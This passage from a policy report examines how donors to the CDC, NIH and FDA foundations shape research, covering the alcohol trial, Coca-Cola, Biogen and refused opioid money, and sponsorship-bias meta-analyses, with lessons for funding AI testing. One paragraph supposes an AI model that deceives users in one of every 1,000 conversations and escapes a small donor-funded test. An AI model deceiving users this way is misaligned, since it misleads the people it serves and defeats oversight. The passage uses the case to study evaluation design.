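Leaving heart failure out of the main outcome made a favourable headline much more likely, without anyone altering the data. If the investigators had included it, the expected difference would have fallen from 105 to 82 and the noise would have risen to 42, under the same assumptions and ignoring people who have more than one kind of event. The chance of detecting a net benefit would have dropped from 83% to about 49%. A later project that imitates the trial using health records shows that a broader measure was possible. MedPath's *Emulation of the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial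 (MACH15)* lists its composite outcome, which includes heart failure, cancer, dementia, injuries and cirrhosis as well as heart attacks and deaths.

The working group reached the same conclusion without doing the calculation. It asked new reviewers to assess the plan, and on their advice it warned that "the trial could show benefits while missing harms". The investigators had disclosed this limitation in 2016, when they told the grant's reviewers that the study was "not powered to identify negative health effects", according to Rabin. The limitation is acceptable in a study of whether alcohol prevents heart attacks, but it is very hard to reconcile with telling an industry group that the study would show moderate drinking to be safe.

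### The defence

Mukamal responded for the investigators that they stood "fully and forcefully" behind the trial. He said that three outside scientific panels and ten ethics boards had approved the protocol, and that no trial can answer every question. He added that this one had enough participants to study death, heart disease and diabetes, and included methods for recording heart failure and cancer.

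Much of this is right. Heart disease is a leading cause of death, so preventing it is a sensible main outcome. Because the investigators counted deaths from any cause, a fatal cancer or a death from heart failure would have counted against alcohol. Recruiting people at high risk is also common practice. If the yearly rate of the main outcome had been 1% instead of 3%, the same trial would have had only about a 39% chance of detecting a 15% reduction. And it would be hard to justify asking a woman with a family history of breast cancer to drink every day for six years.

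His claim that the team had vetted every aspect of the design "with no input or direction whatsoever from private sponsors" is harder to defend. Mitchell and colleagues list 14 topics that the companies and their trade bodies discussed with officials and researchers, including whether breast cancer would be an outcome, whom to exclude, and how the investigators would communicate negative results. One executive suggested a narrower age range. Carlsberg proposed trial sites in Russia, China and Denmark. The trial did have a site in Copenhagen, but it might well have had one there anyway. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and companies produced the biased design together. The emails show that the companies had input, but it is less clear that they changed much. The researchers may have needed little persuading, since they already expected to find a benefit.

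The investigators' later paper on the design makes the narrower claim, quoted by Dynomight, that the companies had no contact with them about the trial after committing the money. That may be true, but a firewall set up after the donor has seen the plan and agreed to pay cannot protect the plan from the donor's influence.

The companies could say that they had accepted NIH's control and had no right to see data early. They also took some risk. George Koob, the institute's director, said in 2017 that the study "could completely backfire" on them. Dynomight similarly argues that if a daily drink did nothing for the participants, who were the people most likely to benefit, it would probably harm everyone else. Readers who knew who had taken part could have drawn that conclusion. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew a week before NIH ended the trial. It said the controversy threatened the study's credibility,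 according to KFF Health News' *Beer Giant Pulls Funding Pledge For NIH Study Following Controversy*.

Dynomight's strongest complaint is that NIH did not openly consider repairing the trial, for example by changing the lead investigator or the design, before giving up the evidence it could have provided. This was a real loss, because when the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed moderate drinking, they reached no conclusion with high certainty. According to the National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*, such certainty is unlikely without a randomised trial.

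Mukamal turned out to be too pessimistic when he called MACH15 "perhaps only opportunity ever" to get clear answers. *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* describes a trial in Spain, paid for by the European Research Council, a public funder, that compares stopping drinking with moderate drinking among more than 10,000 people who already drink. By November 2025 it had assigned more than 7,500 people to the two groups, according to *The Mediterranean diet and cardiovascular disease*. But it will follow them for only four years, which leaves even less time for cancers to appear than MACH15 would have. Publicly funded trials can also be limited in size and duration, so those limits alone can't show that a donor influenced a study. The evidence against MACH15 is the combination of a design that favoured one kind of finding and years of private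 assurances to companies that wanted that finding.

### Honest work on a tilted question

If NIH had let MACH15 finish, the investigators might have assigned people fairly, recorded every heart attack accurately, followed their published analysis plan, and found that a daily drink reduced the main outcome by 15%. That result would have answered whether a daily drink prevents heart attacks and early deaths in older people at high risk of heart disease. But many people, with help from the industry's advertising, would have taken it to mean that a daily drink was good for them.

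In this case, the questions were steered within a single study. An audit of the data would not expose this. Repeating the trial would not expose it either, because the same choice of participants, outcomes and duration would favour the same finding. Someone has to ask before the study begins which harms it could miss and whether its funders would prefer it to miss them.

The same thing could happen in a test of an AI model. Suppose a model deceives its users in one of every 1,000 conversations. Testers who examine 200 conversations have an 18% chance of seeing any deception. If a developer's donation paid for a test of that size, the testers could truthfully report that they had found no deception, and the developer could quote them. Nobody would have altered a result, and the testers might have run as many conversations as the budget allowed.

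The alcohol institute's staff believed in the trial and do not seem to have been after personal gain. Mitchell and colleagues report that the staff thought the trial very unlikely to go ahead without industry money. They therefore had to offer a study the companies would want to fund. A company does not need to threaten or even ask for much when officials need its money, because they will work out for themselves what it wants. Rules against donor interference would not have stopped this, because the staff had invited the donors.

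NIH responded in December 2018 by adding questions about staff contacts with donors to the foundation's form. It required institutes to discuss plans for new grants in public and barred outside scientists from writing the grant advertisements. It also began keeping a central record of partnerships that institutes had turned down for reasons such as reputation, so that a donor refused by one institute could not quietly try another. These changes should make it harder to rig a competition or hide a donor. They do less about an official who follows every rule but proposes, from several worthwhile studies, the one most likely to attract a sponsor.

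## Case reports: gifts taken and refused at the CDC, NIH and FDA foundations

The football and drinking cases became national news, but most gifts to agency foundations attract no attention. A donor and an agency agree on a project, the foundation handles the money, and scientists do the work. These ordinary gifts are better evidence of what donors usually get for their money than the scandals are. The CDC Foundation has taken many, including some from companies that sell drugs, medical tests and soft drinks.

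### Drug companies and the CDC's advice

In 2015 the CDC was publishing recommendations with a disclaimer that it "does not accept commercial support". That May, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (Lenzer, 2015) reported that the agency was taking millions of dollars from industry, directly and indirectly. Industry had given the CDC Foundation about $6.3 million a year over the previous three years, or 21% of its funding, according to BMJ reporting quoted in *Tamiflu conflict of interest* (Gelman, 2016). Corporations still gave $5.1 million in 2025, but their share of the total had fallen below 3%, mainly because governments and charities were giving much more.

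A gift from Roche, which makes the flu drug Tamiflu, helped pay for "Take 3", a CDC campaign that told people to get vaccinated, avoid spreading germs, and take antiviral drugs if a doctor prescribed them. The CDC Foundation told the BMJ that Roche had given $198,000, of which $174,800 went to research on messages about preventing and treating flu. MinnPost's *Revelations CDC's industry funding raise questions about some its decisions* (2015) puts the gift at $193,000. In 2012 Genentech, which Roche owns, gave $600,000 for CDC efforts to promote wider testing and treatment for viral hepatitis. The two companies sold tests and treatments for hepatitis C.

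The CDC might well have given the same advice without Roche's money. But it could have researched the wording of hundreds of messages, and Roche paid for research on one that would tend to sell its drug. It would have been harder to find a sponsor for a message about fresh air, because nobody makes much money when people open windows.

Marcia Angell, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, told Lenzer that dealings with drug companies threatened the CDC's reputation for being free of industry bias. Tom Frieden, the CDC's director, replied that partnerships let the agency "do more, faster" and that it took "a hard, close look" at possible conflicts of interest. He did not answer Lenzer's question about the disclaimer.

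A patient advocate defended the hepatitis staff more forcefully. In NATAP's *CDC Hepatitis C section Under Fire* (2015), he blamed Congress, the White House and the CDC's own leaders for giving the hepatitis section almost no funding, and wrote that it could do nothing without the foundation's money. This is a good argument for taking the gifts, since people with hepatitis would have been worse off if the staff had refused them. But if he was right, the donors had a great deal of influence over the section's work, because staff who depend on gifts for nearly all their projects can only do the ones that someone will pay for.

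### Coca-Cola's gifts and emails

Coca-Cola reported giving the CDC Foundation more than $1 million between 2010 and 2015, mainly to help other countries prevent diseases such as diabetes and heart disease. The foundation recorded further gifts in 2016 and 2017 that the company had left out of its public database.

Maani Hessari, Ruskin and colleagues (2019), in *Public Meets Private*, studied the company's relations with CDC staff over the same period. Ruskin works for the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which made ten freedom of information requests for the correspondence. Three requests produced 86 emails, and three were still pending when the paper was published. The CDC withheld another 105 pages, nearly all as confidential business information.

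Many of the emails show Coca-Cola and CDC staff getting to know each other. Coca-Cola's chief science and health officer congratulated the new head of the CDC's nutrition and obesity division and asked to meet. The following year the CDC official recommended a colleague who wanted a job at Coca-Cola. CDC staff also arranged to visit the company's headquarters, partly to discuss its projects with the CDC Foundation. Afterwards the company sent them research, including an advance copy of a study it had funded, which suggested that earlier work had exaggerated the link between sugary drinks and diabetes. CDC staff passed the material on to colleagues.

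The most damaging exchange, in June 2015, was between Alex Malaspina, a former Coca-Cola executive, and Barbara Bowman, who ran the CDC's heart disease and stroke division. Margaret Chan, who led the World Health Organization (WHO), had named makers of sugary drinks as contributors to obesity and supported restrictions on full-sugar soft drinks. Malaspina called this a serious threat to "our business" and asked Bowman how to start a conversation with the WHO. Bowman replied the same day, suggesting contacts in China, in a US programme against AIDS, and around the philanthropists Bill Gates and Michael Bloomberg. She resigned in 2016 after the exchange became public.

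None of this shows that the gifts led to any favors. Bowman and Malaspina had known each other for some time and met for dinner, so she might have helped him even if Coca-Cola had never given the foundation money. The campaigners also chose whose emails to request, so the sample is a poor guide to the CDC as a whole. But a university in Louisiana gave them emails between Coca-Cola and another CDC scientist that the CDC had not supplied, so the contacts probably went further than the CDC's own releases show.

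The visit to headquarters is the clearest link between gifts and access. A shared project gives company staff an ordinary reason to meet officials, and once they have met, they can talk about other things. Those conversations could influence which studies officials read and which explanations of obesity they take seriously, and this influence would be nearly impossible to trace in the agency's decisions.

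Maani Hessari and colleagues conclude that health agencies should not work with such companies at all. The CDC had already instructed staff in its 2014 guidance to avoid partners whose products cause illness or death "when used as directed". Presumably, the CDC either did not think this described a soft drink or did not consider the question.

In February 2019 two Democratic members of Congress, Chellie Pingree and Rosa DeLauro, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate the CDC's relationship with Coca-Cola and look for a wider pattern. According to CrossFit, a fitness company that had sued the department over its records, Pingree and two colleagues wrote again that September, this time about the department's failure to answer Congress's questions on conflicts of interest. The Office of Government Ethics' *Letter to Representative Pingree* (2019) followed in December.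 It is unclear whether the inspector general ever investigated.

### The CDC's safeguards

In its defence, the CDC Foundation says that the CDC controls every project. The foundation's *Public-Private Partnerships and Conflict of Interest Guidelines* require a CDC expert to write the outline of a project, even when the idea comes from outside. Officials at several levels then review it, ending with the director's office, and the foundation's executives review it again before raising money. If the CDC is not interested, the foundation drops the idea. The contract with the donor gives the CDC control of the content. The law also bars CDC employees from the foundation's board.

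The CDC Foundation's conditions for donors address some of the tactics in the earlier cases. A donor must accept the CDC's judgement on all scientific findings and cannot see the results before the public does. It also cannot revoke its funding or make it depend on anything the CDC does beyond the agreed work. If the NFL's agreement had included that last condition, the NFL would have breached it by withdrawing.

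These rules protect findings well but do much less to stop donors from choosing topics. A CDC expert who writes an outline knows which projects have a willing sponsor. The foundation also requires that a project's results are not "intended for direct monetary benefit for the partner", but companies can usually meet this condition. Roche's profit from a flu message would have been indirect, because a doctor still had to prescribe the drug.

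The CDC asked for outside advice on its gift rules in the spring of 2015. A workgroup led by Sara Rosenbaum, a member of the director's advisory committee, presented its recommendations a year later at a meeting described in CDC (2016). It proposed that the CDC refuse money from four kinds of donor:

- tobacco companies and foundations connected with them;
- other businesses whose products conflict with the CDC's mission and do "unequivocal harm" to public health;
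- private organisations that want to pay for an investigation of their own conduct;
- donors that seek undue influence over the design, management or reporting of a project and won't agree to changes.

The rule against paying for an investigation of oneself came from a real case. It would matter a great deal in AI, because a developer that funded a government test of its own model would be doing much the same thing. A developer could avoid the rule by funding a test that the government ran on every company's models. This would be more respectable, but the developer could still choose a subject on which it expected its model to do well.

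For donors it did not rule out, the workgroup proposed weighing the benefit to public health against the benefit to the donor and the damage to public trust. Signs that would call for closer scrutiny included an implied endorsement of a product, early access to results, a gift that formed part of the donor's wider campaign, and a single dominant funder. Rosenbaum described a "50% trigger" for a dominant funder, although a CDC official said the workgroup had set no threshold for the size of a gift. The CDC would instead keep a running total of each donor's gifts across the agency.

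The workgroup also wanted the CDC to publish its funding priorities and take only gifts that matched them. This proposal deals most directly with donors steering the agency's work, because outsiders could compare what the CDC wanted to study with what donors paid for. It would work only if the priorities were specific and few. Almost any health project fits a priority such as "preventing chronic disease", and a list of 50 priorities would let donors pay for only their favourite ten.

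Rosenbaum observed that 95% of the review was about the source of the money. Knowing the donor helps reviewers guess its motives, but does little to help them predict what the agency will neglect. A charity with nothing to sell could pass every test and still shift the agency's attention.

One such charity, the Gates Foundation, was represented at the meeting by Christopher Elias, a member of the advisory committee. He had declared that his employer supported the CDC through the CDC's foundation. He noted that the workgroup had used a Gates-funded rotavirus programme as an example of a gift that raised concerns, partly because CDC researchers had a proprietary interest in the work. He said he hoped the rules would not restrict the CDC too much in complex partnerships. His points were reasonable and he made them openly, but the CDC had invited an employee of a major donor to comment on rules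 that the agency would apply to such donors.

### The foundation's fee

The workgroup also identified a conflict of interest on the foundation's side. The foundation earns money from the gifts it handles for the agency, as the workgroup pointed out in a passage that Gallo and colleagues quote.

The CDC Foundation typically adds an administrative fee of 16%. It charged 13.5% on Roche's gift, or about $23,000. If it calculated a 16% fee in the same way, as a percentage added to the project money, a $1.5 million gift would provide about $1.29 million for the project and $207,000 for the foundation. Six such fees would roughly equal the $1.25 million that the CDC pays each year towards the foundation's running costs.

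Some of the foundation's staff depend on gifts for their jobs while its executives decide which gifts are acceptable, although the fee pays for real work and the foundation is a charity with no owners to enrich. Judith Monroe, the foundation's new chief executive, told the committee that she strongly supported the recommendations. The workgroup proposed that the CDC apply the same review to every gift, whether or not it came through the foundation. The agency, which does not collect the fee, would then have the final say, but it wants the project and so has its own reason to approve.

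CDC staff have since described how they review gifts. In *Mitigating Ethical Risks in Public-Private Partnerships in Public Health* (2021), Yassanye, Anason and Barrett list questions such as why the donor is offering the money, whether the donor could gain a larger market for a product, and whether the donor's competitors would suffer. Staff also ask what the agency would lose if the project were delayed or never finished. That question is sensible, but it makes the agency's need a reason to accept, so the answer will favour the donor most when the agency has no other way to pay for the project.

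### Seventy-one programmes with one donor each

The CDC Foundation publishes a list of the CDC-led programmes it supports, with the donors and purpose of each. The list for the year to September 2025 has 78 programmes, and 71 of them have a single named donor and a stated purpose, so having a dominant funder is normal.

The Gates Foundation is the only donor to 24 of them, with total commitments of about $63 million over all years. Half of the 24 concern vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, or pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Both kill many young children in poor countries, so this is an excellent use of money. It also clearly shows a donor's interests shaping a public agency's work without anyone having to hide anything or apply pressure.

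Drug, vaccine or test makers are the sole donors to only five programmes. Biogen, one of these donors, gave $1.5 million to speed up newborn screening for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. When the programme began in August 2018, Biogen sold the only approved drug for the disease. The drug works best before symptoms appear, so screening lets doctors treat babies in time. At a list price of about $750,000 for the first year of treatment, two extra patients would bring Biogen as much revenue as it donated.

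Judged by the CDC's own questions, this gift greatly benefits both the public and the donor. The screening may save children's lives, and officials would have been wrong to reject the gift just because Biogen would profit. But other inherited diseases have no expensive drug, and so no company with a reason to pay for screening. If states choose which diseases to screen for first based on gifts, the diseases that are most profitable to treat will tend to come first. Checking the accuracy of the screening tests would not reveal this bias.

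In the second example, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity with no product to sell, gave $500,000 to add three questions on nutrition to a national survey of children's health. The answers will provide national and state figures on the diets of children aged 1 to 17. But parents will answer only so many questions before they give up, so each new question makes it harder to add another. In a few years, researchers may have poor data on some subject that no charity thought of.

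As with the CDC's own list of gifts, a donor's name does not prove that the donor had the idea. The named donor may also be passing on someone else's money. Several of the 71 donors are universities or research organisations that depend largely on grants themselves. CDC officials told the advisory committee that they ask who funds the donor, but the public list does not include the answers.

Having several donors does not always protect a programme's independence either. The list includes a programme that collects data on people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Its donors include Novartis, Pfizer, Sanofi Genzyme, Vertex and three other companies, along with a charitable foundation and a smaller donor. Yassanye and colleagues report that the CDC vetted every donor. No one company could control the programme, and losing one donor would not end it. But drug companies have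 a common interest in finding patients and showing how badly existing care serves them, so spreading the cost among them does not make the choice of disease any more neutral.

### The opioid money NIH refused

In 2018 NIH and its foundation were discussing a partnership with drug companies to address the opioid crisis. Overdoses were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and researchers wanted better addiction treatments and less addictive pain medicines. The drug companies had money, expertise and experimental compounds, but some of them had also sold the painkillers that started the crisis.

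NIH's director asked the foundation's board and a working group of his own advisory committee whether to go ahead. The board met on 16 March 2018 and decided not to seek or accept the companies' money. In a letter to NIH, which Gallo and colleagues quote, the foundation warned of an "unacceptably high risk of public skepticism concerning the eventual scientific outcomes", because some companies might bear responsibility for the crisis. It also feared that its other partnerships would suffer if the public stopped trusting this one.

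The working group advised NIH to use only federal money if it could. If NIH went ahead with a partnership, the group said, companies should pay in full and without preconditions, and NIH should publish its research plan. Full payment would have prevented a repeat of the NFL's withdrawal, and a published plan would have made it harder for companies to negotiate the research questions in private, as the drinks companies had done.

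The director accepted the advice and said that NIH would rely on government funds. NIH launched its programme in April 2018 without cash from the companies, but it kept talking to them about developing medicines for addiction and pain, and agreed to check the value of any non-cash donations they made.

This left companies a way to influence the research. A company that offers an experimental compound makes that compound easier to study than other compounds or non-drug treatments. If it withholds its most promising compounds, NIH will study the others. NIH could limit this influence by deciding what it wanted before asking for contributions, but it could not make a company hand over a compound.

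The foundation's decision was also narrow. Its board objected to this plan, at that time, because the plan relied too heavily on drug companies. The board's stated concern was that people would doubt the results, not that companies would choose the wrong questions. A donor with a better reputation could have offered money for equally one-sided research without raising that concern.

### The FDA's foundation

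Congress at first mistrusted the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which it created in 2007, and for several years barred the FDA from paying towards its running costs. DeLauro, who then chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the FDA's budget, feared that companies would use the foundation to influence their regulator. As late as 2012, the FDA was still preparing to fund it, and a news headline that Gallo and colleagues cite called it "controversial".

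The foundation's bylaws allow at most 5 of up to 17 appointed board members to come from the drug, device, food, cosmetic and biotechnology industries. At least three must come from academic research, two from patient or consumer groups, and one from health care providers. Industry members therefore cannot outvote the rest of a full board, although five who agree can have a lot of influence if the other twelve are divided. The limit applies only to board seats, so a company without one can still offer money for a project it likes, and the board may welcome it.

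Companies and charities have offered the FDA's foundation very little. It had taken in nearly $21 million by 2022, but at most about $15 million of that came from outside the FDA, which had paid it at least $1 million a year since 2016. In 2017 alone, FNIH sent NIH more than the FDA's foundation had taken in altogether by 2022. Some critics concluded that the FDA's foundation had no clear purpose.

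The FDA foundation's closeness to a regulator may have put donors off. A drug company that gives it money while the FDA is reviewing the company's drug invites suspicion, and a charity may not want to join a project that looks like it belongs to the industry. But companies have been willing to pay for research on how the FDA judges products when they could do so through another foundation. Many joined FNIH's biomarker consortium alongside the FDA, and in 2018 the FDA approved the use of one of the consortium's biomarkers, a sign of kidney injury, in drug trials.

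The FDA foundation's low income may also have more ordinary causes. Companies already pay the FDA fees to review their drugs, so they may see little need to give more. The foundation is younger than the other two and lost several years to the dispute in Congress. Few people feel as strongly about better methods of regulation as they do about curing cancer. The low income is consistent with all of these explanations, and a single foundation is not enough evidence to choose between them.

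NIST does not regulate AI developers, so if working closely with a regulator deters donors, a NIST foundation might raise money much more easily than the FDA's has. But it would also lack whatever protection the FDA's foundation gets from donors' fear of looking corrupt.

The FDA foundation's closeness to the FDA has not always kept it from criticising the agency. In 2022 the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, asked the foundation to arrange outside reviews of the agency's food and tobacco programmes. The reviewers found that the food programme had no clear leader and was slow to make decisions, and Califf later put it under a single deputy commissioner. But Califf had chosen which programmes the reviews would cover. Even if a foundation reports honestly on the questions its agency asks, it might never examine the ones the agency would rather avoid.

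### Why NIH could refuse

NIH could afford to turn down the opioid money. It announced at the programme's launch that it was doubling its funding for the research. The CDC's hepatitis staff could not afford to refuse money, if their defender was right about their budget, and the alcohol institute's staff thought their trial would probably never happen without the drinks companies. NIH could also pay for the study the NFL disliked, but only by taking the money from other research.

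The decision on opioids also went to people who were not running the project, before anyone had signed an agreement. Neither the foundation's board nor the working group would lose a study of its own by refusing, and the board had a reason to refuse, because a scandal would have threatened its other donations. In the alcohol case, the staff who wanted the trial had hidden their talks with the companies from the people who might have stopped them. With the NFL, the foundation announced a record gift before anyone knew which researchers the league would object to.

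Finally, the public already blamed opioid makers for many deaths, so accepting their money would have looked terrible immediately. The harm that worried Coca-Cola's critics was slower and easier to dispute. A foundation would have less to fear from accepting an AI developer's money unless that developer had already caused an obvious disaster, and the purpose of testing AI models is to find the danger before then.

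The opioid refusal is public because it involved a national emergency and a programme that NIH had already discussed openly. The CDC Foundation also says that it declines partners with "unacceptable expectations", but it does not publish a list of the partners it has declined, so outsiders can't tell how often it does so.

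## Statistical studies of what sponsors change in research

To measure how often sponsors influence research, and how large the effect usually is, researchers gather many similar studies, sort them by who paid, and compare the findings. Case reports can't show either. Most of this work has been done in medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare their funding, and that trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough for analysts to pool the results.

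### How often sponsored trials favour the sponsor

The strongest of these comparisons probably comes from Cochrane, which reviews the evidence on medical treatments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total.

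The review reports most of its findings as risk ratios, which here means the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. If 50% of other studies favoured a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
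| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The evidence is strongest on whether products work, though the reviewers rated even that as only moderate in quality. There is too little evidence on harms to say anything. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, so some of the bias probably entered when people wrote up the findings.

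By the usual standards of quality, sponsored studies were no worse than others. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how investigators assigned patients at random, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. They concluded that there is an industry bias that standard quality checks can't explain.

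### Why the gap exists

Sponsored trials could succeed more often even if everyone running them were neutral. A company has usually studied a drug for years before it pays for a large trial, so it may mostly back drugs that are likely to work.

Companies can also choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the product with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawlessly run trial of this kind can leave doctors not knowing whether a competitor's drug is better. The company has steered the research question, although the statistics record this as a favourable result.

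Selective publication alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose a company runs 100 trials, none of them flawed, comparing its drug with an equally good rival. By luck, about 50 will favour its drug. If the company publishes all of those but only half of the others, 50 of the 75 published trials, or 67%, will favour the drug. Independent researchers who published everything would report 50%. The risk ratio would be 1.33, close to what the Cochrane reviewers found.

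Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated these explanations by comparing trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Across the dataset, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker or marketer was involved in the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without that involvement. It was also 73% more likely to rank as the best drug in its trial. Because the drugs and competitors were the same, these figures can't be explained by companies backing better drugs or choosing weaker competitors. Oostrom found that companies also do both, which probably explains part of the gap in broader comparisons such as Cochrane's.

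Most of the effect came from which trials were published. It shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, but changed little when she adjusted for the length of the trial, the dose, and the number and characteristics of patients. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials publicly before starting them. Other research practices were changing over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Companies may also have chosen design features that the data did not record.

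If AI testing works similarly, a donor's power over results will depend a lot on who decides what to publish. A public evaluation body that announced its tests in advance and published every result would block the main way drug companies seem to have biased the published evidence on psychiatric drugs. The CDC Foundation's rule that donors may not see results before the public does is a step in that direction.

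Some scholars object to calling any of this a "funding bias". Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, argues that under Cochrane's own definition a bias needs a known mechanism and evidence that the mechanism produces systematic error, and that industry funding has neither. The paper also criticises Miriam Solomon's proposal to shrink the results of sponsored trials by a standard factor. In her example, a drug that seemed to make pain relief three times as likely would count as making it only 1.46 times as likely. This rule would understate the benefit found by an honest trial of a good drug, and Roig-Loscertales is right that a gap in favourable results does not by itself measure error. But Oostrom's work identifies a mechanism, selective publication, and estimates how much it matters for one group of drugs.

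### Paying for a trial and influencing it

A drug company often designs the trial it pays for, or employs some of the people who run it. An agency foundation is supposed to accept a donor's money while keeping the donor away from the research. The medical findings apply to these foundations only if money affects research even when the donor has no control over it.

*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies, covering 2,725 trials, that had compared company-funded trials with similar trials in the same meta-analysis. It measured the difference as a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that company-funded trials estimated a larger treatment benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

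They had also planned to split the studies into two groups. In the studies that looked only at who had paid, the ratio was 1.06, no sign of exaggeration. In the studies that looked at the risk that a company had influenced the trial, the ratio was 0.88, an exaggeration of 12%. If independent trials found that a treatment cut the odds of death by 20% (an odds ratio of 0.80), trials with a high risk of company influence would find a cut of about 30% on average, because 0.80 × 0.88 is roughly 0.70.

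This is encouraging for agency foundations, since it suggests that a firewall could remove much of the bias in results. But the finding is fragile, because the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, and Nejstgaard and colleagues themselves call for confirmation. A larger project that includes the same researchers has assembled 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 for commercial funding in general, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. That figure is based on only about a fifth of the data, but if it holds, company funding is associated with somewhat exaggerated effects even when nobody has checked for company control. More than a third of the 4,936 trials did not report who had funded them, which limits what any analysis of this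 kind can find.

A firewall also has to exist in practice. The alcohol institute gave itself sole control of its drinking trial on paper, but its staff discussed the design with the companies. A statistician sorting trials by their formal arrangements would probably have wrongly classed that trial as independent of the companies.

### The topics companies pay for

Sponsors' influence on which questions researchers study is harder to measure, because nobody can count the studies that never happened. The main evidence is a 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, summarised in the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). They searched for studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas in any field and found 36. According to *Influencing the science* (2018), a post about the review on the blog Socialism Or Your Money Back,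 more than half were about medicine, four were about tobacco, three about food and three about plant or animal biotechnology.

Nineteen of the 36 studies compared topics by sponsor and found that companies tend to favour research on things that can be sold. Medical companies, for instance, pay for research on drugs and devices that could earn a lot of money. The studies were too varied to pool into a single estimate like the Cochrane risk ratio, so the overall strength of this tendency is unknown.

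Another seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which show intent in a way that a count of topics can't. Companies set research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits, then promoted those agendas through conferences and committees. The last ten studies asked researchers about their experience. Those who took industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses, but researchers' opinions about industry's role tended to match whether they accepted its money.

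Researchers' own accounts of what influences their work may also be unreliable because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out, people may not notice outside influences on what they choose to study. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about whether ties to industry skew university research agendas at all.

In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017) examined 213 trials of ways to reduce obesity. Two-thirds of the trials with food-industry sponsors tested changes in specific nutrients, such as fat or protein. Dietary behaviour was the subject of 33.1% of industry-funded trials, compared with 66.9% of the others. A company can advertise a product as low in fat, but it would find it harder to make money from people changing how they eat. Yet trials of whole diets were rare whoever funded them, making up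 0.9% of the total, so industry funding can't be the only reason researchers neglected them.

For *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, published by Cambridge University Press, some of the same researchers then searched the websites of ten large food and drink companies. They found usable lists of funded projects for only two, Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre belonging to Mars. Of the 204 publications from those projects, 40.7% were about physical activity and 22.1% about particular nutrients. A soft drink company has an obvious reason to prefer obesity research that focuses on exercise. But the two companies that disclosed enough to study may not be typical, and the analysis had no comparison group.

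Estimates of how much industry funding biases nutrition research vary widely. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and juice, in which the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites later work in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings. The two figures measure different things, and the drinks analysis looked only at the health effects of products that the sponsors sold, where they had most to lose.

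Differences in topic do not prove that sponsors changed what any scientist chose to study. Coca-Cola could have funded scientists who already studied exercise. Its money might also have added studies without displacing any. If a field has 50 studies of diet and 50 of exercise, and a company pays for 50 more on exercise, the share on diet falls from a half to a third even though nobody has dropped a project. Extra sponsored work matters more at a small testing centre than in a large field, because the same few specialists would have to run the added tests and would have less time for others. A firewall would not prevent this, since the donor and the foundation agree on the topic before the research begins.

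### What is known about charities

Charities have no product to sell, and there is much less statistical work on how their preferences affect research. Most studies of company funding can't isolate the influence of charities, because they compare industry with all other funders and so group charity-funded trials with government-funded ones. If charities also favour certain topics or findings, that bias is part of the baseline against which researchers measure companies.

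Many of the Gates Foundation's gifts on the CDC Foundation's list of programmes are for vaccines, but the list can't show whether donors change what the CDC studies, because the CDC might have picked the same diseases with its own money. Finding out would require a record of what the agency's scientists wanted to study before they knew which donors were interested.

Charities may not be neutral funders, although the studies of companies treat them as neutral. A charity that exists to fight one danger has reasons to fund research on that danger, and it may be slow to pay for a study that could show the danger to be small. The medical statistics do not show whether this biases results or only narrows the choice of questions.

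### Company money and company research in AI

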